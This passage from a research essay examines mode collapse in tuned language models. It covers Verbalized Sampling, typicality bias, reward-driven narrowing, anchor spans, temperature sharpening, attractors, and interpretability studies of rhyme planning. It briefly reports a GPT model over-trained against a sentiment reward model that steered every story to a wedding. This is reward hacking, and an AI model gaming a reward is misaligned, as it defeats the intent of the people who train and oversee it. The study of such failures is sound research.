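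### How much variety a prompt restores

Zhang and colleagues also propose a prompt called Verbalized Sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. To get more unusual results, the user can ask for responses that each have a probability below 0.10.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model's most likely answer depends on the kind of request. For "tell me a joke", it is one particular joke. For a request for several jokes with probabilities, it is a list, which can contain variety even if the model returns the same list every time. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the stated distribution was close to the frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a divergence of 0.12, where 0 would be a perfect match. When asked directly for a state, models kept returning a few, such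 as California and Texas.

For creative writing, the researchers collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. They measured diversity by converting the responses to vectors and averaging the dissimilarity between pairs. Verbalized Sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. When asked directly for stories opening with "Without a goodbye", a model produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote one story about a friend who announces a move to Patagonia by email, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

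The most useful experiment for finding the cause tests Tülu 3 70B at each stage of training, using the checkpoints its developers released. On the poem task, the base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct prompting, diversity fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. The final model therefore kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity with direct prompting, compared with 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The preference stage used DPO, which is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF with a drift penalty.

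Instruction tuning, which came before preference tuning, accounts for about 25 of the 35 percentage points lost. Typicality bias in raters' comparisons cannot explain that part, because instruction tuning uses no comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* showed experimentally that instruction tuning does not always narrow a model.

A prompt cannot restore a lost ability, so the recovered variety is evidence against capability loss as the main cause of the narrowing. It is little evidence that typicality bias is the cause, because asking for a distribution might work just as well if the instruction-tuning examples had caused the narrowing. It also doesn't show whether the model was acting from habit or avoiding low scores. An unusual story is a riskier reply to a plain request than to one that asks for unlikely stories, so a model that avoided low scores could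 respond to the prompt in the same way as one acting from habit.

The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions. The basic form of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in the larger models, and variants that added step-by-step thinking or several turns of conversation avoided the loss. The added variety also helped in making training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each and trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% without the extra training, 30.6% with problems from direct prompts, and 37.5% with problems from the best version of Verbalized Sampling.

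It is less clear that the probabilities matter. People rated how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale, and the averages were 1.83 for direct prompting, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. For poems the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities seemed to help more there. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a request to list all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the valid ones with Verbalized Sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. For factual lists, at least, most of the added variety appears to come from asking for many answers at once.

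### Does maximising reward narrow outputs by itself?

The typicality bias explanation attributes a model's narrower range of outputs to biased ratings. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that the range would narrow even with unbiased scores, because training maximises the average reward.

They consider a model that chooses among outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and receives a reward $r_i$ at the end. The advantage $a_i$ of an outcome is its reward minus the current average. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, the ratio between two outcomes changes as

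$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, because the model learns more often from outcomes it produces more often. Take outcomes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying by probability gives 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B, so A's lead over B grows even though their rewards are equal. The next update starts from this larger lead and increases it again.

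Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable. If all outcomes earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and no probability would change. In the example, the advantages of A and B shrink as C disappears, and A gains on B more slowly. The argument also considers only average reward. They write that a KL penalty makes no difference to the equation, but adding one changes the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that the optimum with a penalty keeps the base model's ratio between equally rewarded responses. The outputs would still lack variety if the base model heavily favoured one of those responses.

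In the simplest experiment, a program moved through a grid towards one of two end points with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. Sinha and colleagues trained the program with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The program found both end points early in training, but by the end of training it went to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite a bonus for entropy.

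Inverse probability scaling, the proposed remedy, divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency. A rare success then counts for more than a common one, and the factor $p_i$ cancels. In theory, outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. In the grid, the program continued to reach both end points.

They also trained a small language model, Gemma 3 4B Instruct, on puzzles with several valid answers, using a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for any valid answer. The table gives the share of the valid answers that the trained model produced over repeated samples.

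| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a further test, on designing drug molecules, training with the scaled reward produced 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, a standard method.

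The puzzle results show that the form of the reward has a large effect on variety, even with a penalty. The comparison is between training methods and doesn't include Gemma before training, so it can't show how much variety GRPO removed. Since every valid answer earned the same reward, some of the narrowness seen after ordinary training may have been there already.

Poems are also harder to count than puzzle answers. Inverse probability scaling depends on how often each outcome occurs in a group of samples, and two poems are almost never identical. Someone would have to decide when two poems count as the same outcome, for instance when both rhyme.

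### What changing the reward could show

Several training methods already reward unusual outputs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that selects rare but high-quality responses as the preferred examples, one that gives unique answers more weight and one that adds explicit rewards for novelty and surprise. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good responses that the base model finds unlikely. From the ratio formula, two responses become equally probable when

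$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\right]$$

so the less likely response needs a bonus of exactly that size. This is typicality bias in reverse. Setting $\alpha=-\beta$ in the formula of Zhang and colleagues makes $\gamma$ zero, and all equally good responses become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their method made language models' outputs more diverse without lowering quality.

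To test whether training causes a retreat to familiar verse, researchers could tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, with scores that differ only in a bonus for familiarity. If the copy without the bonus wrote free verse on request and the other copy rhymed, the bonus would have caused the rhyming. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test, and they leave correcting biased reward models to future work. Their evidence that typicality bias causes mode collapse therefore comes only from the ratings and the derivation.

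Even a clear result would not show whether the rhyming was a habit or served a goal, because removing the bonus would make both less likely to form. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about the scores and see whether its rhyming changes before any new reward has reinforced the change.

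## Do tuned models stay in text they find predictable?

If a tuned model keeps to text it is sure of, its next-token confidence should be higher in its own writing than in text written by people. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in RLHF-tuned models and suggests that they may be "staying within a region of confidence" as they write. That sounds much like Gwern's account of ChatGPT and its "safe" regions of poetry. But mode collapse from any cause would produce the same pattern.

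### Confidence on a model's own text

Li and colleagues compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with their RLHF-tuned versions. They had the models continue the openings of existing documents and recorded the next-token probabilities at every step. They then recorded the same probabilities on human-written text.

An RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on its own text, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model on its own text. The RLHF models were noticeably less confident on human text than on their own, and this difference was much smaller for the base models.

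As a rough measure of uncertainty, Li and colleagues also counted the tokens with a probability above $10^{-8}$ at each step. On its own text, an RLHF model had far fewer such tokens than a base model. On human text it had slightly more, so they describe RLHF models as less certain than base models about human writing. The count describes the unlikely end of the distribution, so a higher count doesn't mean that the top token was less probable.

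The RLHF models were also worse than their base models at predicting what people had written. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, news stories published after the models' release, and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF models had higher (worse) perplexity on all nine, even on the conversations, which resemble the text they were tuned to write.

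Li and colleagues trained both the base and RLHF models further on text from the same collections to see whether the ability was easy to restore. The RLHF models still did worse. The researchers conclude only that recovery is not trivial, and the experiment supports about as much. Because the base models had the same extra training, the RLHF models may have improved and still lagged behind, and longer training might have closed the gap.

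### Passages that keep coming back

In another experiment, Li and colleagues took 80 short prompts, such as a question about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, and collected 100 continuations of each prompt from every model. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of an RLHF model's continuations. A quarter of the continuations shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

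Counting exact sequences misses passages that differ by a word or two. Li and colleagues therefore aligned the 100 continuations with MAFFT, a program biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. The RLHF continuations overlapped heavily throughout, especially near the beginning and the end. They call a passage of at least 30 characters an "anchor span" if it recurs at the same place in at least 20% of the continuations. Nearly all the answers about Python and JavaScript contained the same anchor spans in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base model's continuations had no such shared structure.

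Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint that lets a model prepare for what it will write later. They tested this with a probe, a simple linear model that they used to predict tokens up to three positions beyond the next one from the internal activations at the 28th of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. The probe was more accurate for the RLHF model's own text than for the base model's. However, as they acknowledge, text with less variety is easier to predict, so the result is not separate evidence of planning.

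The base model's activations also predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's activations predicted the base model's text. This suggests that the RLHF model mostly writes text that the base model could also have written, but covers less of the base model's range.

### The main confound

The average negative log-probability that a model assigns to its own responses is the entropy of its outputs, so high confidence in its own text shows only that those outputs vary little.

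The comparison with human text partly addresses this problem. If tuning had made a model more confident everywhere, its confidence would have risen on human text too, leaving fewer tokens above the $10^{-8}$ threshold. But the narrowing may be uneven. RLHF trains a model on its own responses, so its probabilities change most directly on that kind of text. This alone could produce a large gap between its own text and human text.

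Li and colleagues also tried to match the models for diversity using nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p$ at 0.9 for both 70B models, 81% of the base model's four-token sequences were unique, against 44% for the RLHF model. Lowering $p$ to 0.7 for the base model reduced its share to 49%. The RLHF continuations still overlapped more, so a general lack of variety does not fully explain the anchor spans. Most of the RLHF model's variety is between the recurring passages.

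The control is less useful for comparing confidence. After matching, the RLHF model was still more confident on its own text than the base model, even when the base model always wrote its most probable token. But lowering $p$ limits which tokens the program may draw without changing the probabilities the base model computed before the cut, so the comparison is still between a wide distribution and a narrow one.

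A more recent experiment changes the text that a model has to continue. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowness by the branching factor:

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the whole output, computed with natural logarithms, and $N$ is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Most of the tests used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories, with 50 outputs per prompt.

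Tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop was steepest at the start of a response, where in some cases it fell from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 62 billion equally likely continuations and the tuned model about six.

The branching factor also tended to fall as a text grew longer, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens of the same length and let the model continue. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. Tuning lowered the overall level and affected how quickly the fall resumed.

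Models become more predictable whenever they continue their own text, so this trend is not a sign that tuning created a goal. The experiment measures only how many tokens are plausible. It does not show whether a tuned model returns to the same content after a disturbance, which the next section covers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly teaches a model to begin with stock phrases such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the base model Llama 3 70B write responses but used a small tuned model to supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor then fell. Stock openings could therefore produce much of the later confidence. But the small model's words replaced the base model's exactly where the base model was least certain, so part of the fall may come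 from removing those uncertain choices.

### Is tuning only a lower temperature?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, suggested a simpler explanation in a reply to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). He thought that much of what a model learns in tuning is to give the answer it would have given at temperature zero, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. Scaling up all the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, would in his view produce much the same behaviour. But he said that tuning clearly does something slightly more sophisticated, because tuned models avoid some of the faults of text generated at temperature zero.

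In its purest form, this sharpening hypothesis makes an exact prediction. Multiplying every logit by a number $c$ raises each probability to the power $c$, before rescaling:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}\propto p_{\text{base}}^{\,c}$$

Since sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$, setting $T$ equal to $c$ should restore the base model's distribution.

The post that Christiano was answering contained a test of this kind. Its author asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, "Are bugs real?" and often got the reply that there was no one answer. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9, the replies still followed the same template at first, but a nonsense word soon appeared and the rest was word salad.

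Little change at 1.4 is compatible with sharpening, because $c$ might be larger than 1.4. The result at 1.9 is harder to explain, because no single value of $c$ fits both the frequent nonsense and the strong attachment to a template that the base model did not share. If $c$ were above 1.9, the model should still have been at least as coherent as the base model at its normal temperature. A value below 1.9 would explain the nonsense, but then the model should have favoured the template even less than the base model did.

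A different kind of narrowing could produce this result. Suppose, for example, that the template's next word has a probability of about 99.1%, nine sensible alternatives have 0.1% each, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

| Temperature | Template | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 1.9 | 54% | 13% | 33% |

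As temperature rises, nonsensical words together become more likely than the sensible alternatives because there are so many more of them. Restoring variety would require making only the sensible alternatives more likely, but a higher temperature raises the probability of both.

The test used one question and a few replies, and it did not test RLHF. A correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, although nearly everyone had assumed it used RLHF. The test also doesn't refute typicality bias, which acts on whole responses rather than on individual tokens.

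Separate evidence shows that tuning also changes the order in which models rank words. Sharpening alone makes the top word more probable but never changes the ranking. Li and colleagues tested the ranking with the Shannon game, which counts how many wrong words a model ranks above the right one. On the final words of narrative passages, Llama 2 7B needed 7.62 guesses on average before tuning and 9.99 after RLHF, and the 70B models needed 6.18 and 8.64. Pure sharpening would have left these figures unchanged. The 70B models still got the exact word almost equally often, 67.6% of the time before tuning and 66.5% after it, so much of the reordering must have been further down the list.

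The evidence from random numbers is more mixed. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 often chose 97 when asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, while the older base model davinci slightly preferred 42. The two models' rankings of the other numbers seemed unrelated. This is evidence against sharpening, though OpenAI probably did not make text-davinci-002 from davinci.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made a cleaner comparison between Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform, while the tuned models' answers were strongly biased toward 7. Since 7 was also the base models' most common answer, tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias, as Christiano's explanation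 predicts. But the tuned models' bias remained when West and Potts adjusted the temperature to account for the difference in entropy, so tuning did more than sharpen the distribution.

The tuned models' preference for 7 reflects how they answer a request for one number, not a lost ability to name the others. When West and Potts asked for ten random integers at once, the counts became far more even, and at 70B some tuned models' counts were more even than the base model's. The tuned models seldom repeated a number. Their lists most often had no repeats, while truly random lists and the base models' lists most often had three. The tuned models' lists are not random, but they look random to people, who also tend to avoid repeats.

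### Does RLHF narrow models more than supervised tuning?

The discovery that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model left open whether RLHF is especially likely to cause collapse. A March 2023 post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argues that it is not. It compares three related OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, the supervised text-davinci-002 and the RLHF-tuned text-davinci-003.

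On the original prompt for a random integer, the supervised model collapsed to 97 but the RLHF model did not. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, although the post later calls this result weaker than hoped because text-davinci-002 does not seem to have answered with a number. Across four prompts, two of them imitating computer code, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones.

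The post's other argument is theoretical: RLHF's drift penalty limits how far entropy can fall, while ordinary supervised tuning usually has no such penalty. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because InstructGPT's penalty measured drift from the instruction-tuned model and so would not have prevented a loss of variety during instruction tuning.

Commenters objected to the measurements. One pointed out that the post had at first used davinci as the base model, and its author then added code-davinci-002. Another thought next-token entropy was the wrong quantity to measure, because a model could have many ways to word each sentence of a story and still end every story at a wedding. The same commenter had spent hours generating Japanese-style verse and found text-davinci-003 much more uniform than text-davinci-002. The post's author had tried to compare the meanings of whole responses with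 an OpenAI tool but gave up because it rated similar texts as far apart.

This is a good objection, and it applies especially to random integers because the whole answer is one or two tokens long. The post was also updated after OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that RLHF had made the model's probabilities less well calibrated and lower in entropy on some tasks. Its author kept to the narrower claim that there was no strong argument for RLHF causing more collapse than other tuning.

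Later measurements mostly support the narrower claim. Yang and colleagues tracked the branching factor through successive stages of training on a story-writing task. In one publicly released series of models, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during instruction tuning. DPO and PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF in InstructGPT, each lowered it further to 2.17. About nine-tenths of the total drop therefore came before any preference training. An iterative form of DPO, which collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs, lowered it less.

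The effects of instruction tuning and preference training vary between models. In OLMo 2 7B, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13B version the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 produced random integers more uniformly than any version with preference training. Preference training can thus add to the narrowing, but avoiding bad ratings does not explain the narrowing from instruction tuning, which is often larger and involves no ratings.

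Yang and colleagues' study has since appeared in a journal, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a version of it as a chapter. The study's models, some of them trained to reason at length, date from 2023 to 2025, so its ratios may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. On exam questions, two of these reasoning models, which DeepSeek built from Llama, had lower branching factors than ordinary tuned Llama models. This was true at every length, including the first few tokens, so their longer answers do not explain the difference.

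### Must an agent keep its own future predictable?

Li and colleagues think narrowing is more than a side effect of current training. They argue that because sampling is random, a model that spreads its probability widely has little control over what it writes next. One bad token can spoil what follows, because the model has to continue from it. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being an error, a 200-token answer would contain at least one error 87% of the time.

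Randomness also makes planning harder. If chance decides which state $s$ comes next, the expected reward is an average over the possible states, and an average cannot exceed the best of them:

$$\sum_{s}P(s)\,R(s)\le \max_{s}R(s)$$

An agent that could choose the next state would do at least as well as one that could not. A model gains something like that choice when it puts nearly all its probability on a few passages, which lets it prepare for what it will write later. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed size must give up some of its ability to predict arbitrary text to act well.

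They come closest to the avoidance explanation when they discuss training. RLHF starts with a base model whose text is highly random, and they suggest that models settle on passages that have already earned high reward because repeating them is less risky than exploring. This would explain why training favours such passages, but as with familiar verse in the earlier example, it doesn't require a model to estimate the risk when it writes.

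The argument also assumes that planning requires more predictability than it does. A writer can plan a story's ending without fixing the wording, and can adjust the plan after an unexpected sentence. Planning might explain why answers about Python and JavaScript all cover the same points, but it less obviously explains why they use the same words.

Yang and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and had the model write new endings. Accuracy fell, which they take as evidence that the model had committed to its original path. However, new endings drawn from the same model after the same openings should be as accurate on average as the old ones. The drop suggests that the original answers were selected in some way or that the sampling differed.

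Games provide a test in which being predictable is a disadvantage. West and Potts had their Llama models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that could read the probabilities of their next move and play the best reply. The models saw the results of earlier rounds. In a second game, they chose one of several hiding places and the program guessed which one. The table gives wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds, for the 70B models.

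| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Instruction tuning only (Tulu) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO (Tulu) | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Meta's own tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The tuned models stayed predictable in the game even when this made them lose, as we would expect if predictability were a habit carried over from other tasks. This is evidence against the idea that they narrow their outputs only when it helps them succeed. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they avoid outputs likely to get bad ratings, because a predictable reply that loses the game might still be rated well if raters judge its form and not the result.

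West and Potts also found that, in rock paper scissors, the tuned models put more probability on a single move after a win or a tie than after a loss. If the models fell back on predictable moves when they predicted a poor result, we would expect them to put more probability on a single move after a loss.

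## Do tuned models plan ahead and return when pushed off course?

When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's text with random tokens, the model soon became confident about its next words again. But a model can regain confidence on a different subject. If tuned models steer towards safe text, as Gwern suggested when ChatGPT kept rhyming, a disturbed model should return to the same kind of content, and may even prepare for it.

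### The walker and the ball

Reaching the same end by different routes is a common sign of goal-directed behaviour. Someone walking to a station who finds a street closed takes another street and still arrives. This is easy to explain if the walker has the station in mind and picks each turn to get there.

Returning to course after a push is only weak evidence of a goal. A ball released anywhere on the side of a valley ends up at the bottom by following the slope, without any representation of the bottom. Taking a detour is better evidence. If a wall is in the way, the ball comes to rest against it, while a person walking to a station will turn back, away from the station, to get round it.

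A language model can behave like the ball. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of moving to a stock conclusion after each sentence, whatever it has written so far, and never leaves that conclusion afterwards. It will reach the conclusion within ten sentences in 97% of its texts. If someone rewrote an early sentence, the model would usually still come back to the same ending, even though it never represented that ending in advance.

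### Endings that survive a change

The pseudonymous researcher janus, who ran the temperature test on "Are bugs real?", also changed one word in the middle of text-davinci-002's temperature-zero reply, from "there" to "bugs", and had the model continue from that point. The original reply ended by leaving it up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. After the change, the model adjusted the rest of the sentence to fit and then reached nearly the same ending, with the clauses in a different order.

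Next, janus rewrote the second sentence so that people who accept bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". This time the model reproduced the final sentence word for word. After several more changes, one reply ended differently, concluding that bugs are probably real. The model was still highly confident of each word, so its confidence did not depend on the stock ending.

janus called such endings attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems like the ball in the valley, and found none in the older base model davinci, even at low temperatures. There was also an example from fiction. janus had the model write anecdotes in the style of the web forum 4chan about a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The narrator kept leaving just as the story got going, and restarting from a slightly later point led to much the same outcome. Since the training examples probably contained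 few such stories, janus doubted that the model was repeating a memorised reply. The behaviour seemed to janus more like that of a goal-directed agent than of a program that simulates possible texts, though janus did not claim to know what this meant.

A commenter inserted an accusation of murder into a wedding toast, and the text became wholesome again. The commenter proposed an explanation that doesn't assume the model has a goal. If tuning made the model predict text from a world where people are rarely hostile, it would predict that a hostile sentence is a brief exception and that the text will return to normal. This explanation is close to the conditioning hypothesis that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

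The tests are also weaker evidence about RLHF than janus first thought, because text-davinci-002 was probably not an RLHF model. The post's title originally mentioned RLHF, but janus later removed it. The model's supervised tuning trained it to imitate highly rated outputs, but did not push it away from its own low-rated attempts. It therefore had little opportunity to learn which outputs to avoid, and habit is the simpler explanation for its return to the stock ending.

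Avoidance and habit both predict that the model will return to its original course, but only avoidance predicts a stronger return when the inserted text looks risky. janus tried only a few insertions and did not choose them to test this difference.

### The wedding parties

Paul Christiano told janus about a more extreme case from his time at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. The model usually got there by a reasonable series of events, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

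Training would also have reinforced the section break, which looks something like the walker's detour because the model switched routes. Any text that reached a wedding scored well, including text that started again to get there, so the model could have learned both routes without representing the wedding as a goal.

Christiano thought the sentiment scorer was a weak predictor, probably much more confident that weddings were positive than that other happy events were. If so, the scorer's confidence mattered, rather than the language model's. The story illustrates how training concentrates on whatever scores highest, but it is little evidence of whether a language model avoids text it is unsure of.

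It is a weak source. janus retold a conversation from memory and introduced it as "something like this". There are no published transcripts or counts, and the researchers had tried only openings from a collection of fiction. Christiano discussed the case in the comments without disputing it, so something like it probably happened, but the details are uncertain.

### Two guesses about planning

Gwern suspected that ChatGPT chose its rhymes in advance, because he thought it rhymed too well to be improvising. A model that ended one line on any plausible word would then have to end the next on a word that fitted the sound, the grammar and the sense. He thought the base GPT-3 already did some of this planning and tuned models did more.

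Christiano guessed that a tuned model looks ahead about as much as its base model but gives the result more weight. A base model might predict several good ways for a text to continue, but it can raise the probability of their opening words only slightly, because human text usually continues in other ways. Tuning rewards the good continuations, so the model learns to raise the probability of those words further.

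Suppose a base model predicts that opening the next line with "His" will lead to a good rhyme, and this signal adds 0.5 to the word's logit, multiplying its odds by about 1.6 (the numbers are invented). If tuning made the signal six times as strong, it would add 3 to the logit and multiply the odds by about 20. The tuned model would appear to plan much more, even though its predictions about later words had not changed. This guess requires tuning to scale up only the signal from looking ahead, whereas the sharpening hypothesis has it scale up every logit.

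Christiano thought outsiders could test this using only the models' outputs. Gwern was doubtful, because base models often end a poem early or add a comment about it. If tuning only removed those continuations, the model would rhyme more often without planning more. A tuned model might also plan more and then always pick one safe rhyme, which would hide the planning. He suggested the question as a test for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models.

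### Finding a plan inside a model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a plan for a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned model. They used a second model to break Haiku's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. The prompt was a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before Haiku had started the next line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Haiku then wrote a line comparing the man's hunger to a starving rabbit.

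When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku called the hunger "a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had influenced the words before it as well as the ending. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

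The suppression experiment disturbs the model internally and tests how it responds. With its preferred word suppressed, Haiku still produced a rhyme, which is a little like reaching the same goal by another route. However, "habit" was already active, so suppressing the stronger candidate may simply have left "habit" as the strongest.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model represents something about a later word, such as its sound, at an early position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Planning counts as successful only if the representation helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

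The emphasis on causes matters because a later word can be predictable without being planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task needs no planning. The probe Li and colleagues used on RLHF models has the same weakness.

Hanna and Ameisen used stories to demonstrate the problem. A probe on the activations at the end of a prompt could often predict which animal some models would introduce in the next sentence. But when they replaced those activations with ones from another prompt, the models switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

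### Does tuning add planning?

The broadest comparison of base and tuned models is by Maar and colleagues, who tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and had the models complete couplets. To change a model's plan, they steered it, which means adding a vector to its activations:

$$s_{A\to B}=1.5\,(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)$$

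Here $\bar{x}_A$ is the average activation at the end of first lines that rhyme in family $A$, and $\bar{x}_B$ is the same for family $B$. They added the vector at only one token, usually the last word of the first line. When they steered towards "-ight", a model that would have ended its second line with "where true joy will sing" wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead.

In a test for backward planning, each model saw only the second of a rhyming pair of lines, without its last word, and had to supply that word. With the first line missing, a word from the right rhyme family should appear more often than chance only if the rest of the second line led up to it. Such words did appear more often than chance in every model, base and tuned.

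The tuned models rhymed more often than their base versions and generally scored higher on planning, so Maar and colleagues suggest that tuning "may boost planning". That fits Gwern's guess, but Christiano's could also explain it, because putting more weight on an existing plan would also make a model rhyme more often and respond more to steering. All the planning measures rose with rhyming ability, so part of the difference in planning scores may only reflect how often each model rhymed.

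Mode collapse could also inflate the results of the deletion test. If a line ends "sun and", a base model might supply "rain" 60% of the time and a more confident tuned model 90%. The tuned model would score higher even if it had done no more to prepare for the word.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* looks more closely at the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as a plan only if it promotes a later word and suppressing it early both removes that word and changes the words in between. By this standard, the tuned model did not plan its rhyme for the carrot line. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

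Nainani and colleagues took 60 programming tasks that the tuned model had solved and could classify its approach in 24 of them. It planned ahead in 13 and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planned ones would have been about 1%. But the planned tasks may just have been harder, and choosing tasks that the tuned model had solved put the base model at a disadvantage.

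The failures are more informative. In one task, the models had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Both models planned for the "2" in the correct formula, but the base model also planned for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. In another task, the tuned model planned to sort some digits, while the base model planned to use a "max" function and failed.

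Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning rather than creating it. This is closer to Christiano's guess than to Gwern's, except that tuning seems to change which plan the model follows as well as how strongly it follows it. The evidence comes from a few programs written by one small model, and the feature-extraction tool was trained on the base version, so it may have represented the tuned version less accurately.

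Tuning does not always improve planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen 3 models on sentences in which a later word determines an earlier one. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", for example, a model has to anticipate "accountant". The base models were slightly better at this than the tuned ones. The tuned models did much better on sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer, 1, calls for "is" instead of "are". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this difference to the large amount of mathematics in the tuning data.

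They also suggest why reinforcement learning might increase planning. In pretraining, a model that predicts "a" when the text has "an" still receives the correct word before its next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words. This explanation would support Gwern's view, but they did not test it. The comparisons use finished tuned models, so they cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning.

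### How far ahead, and where?

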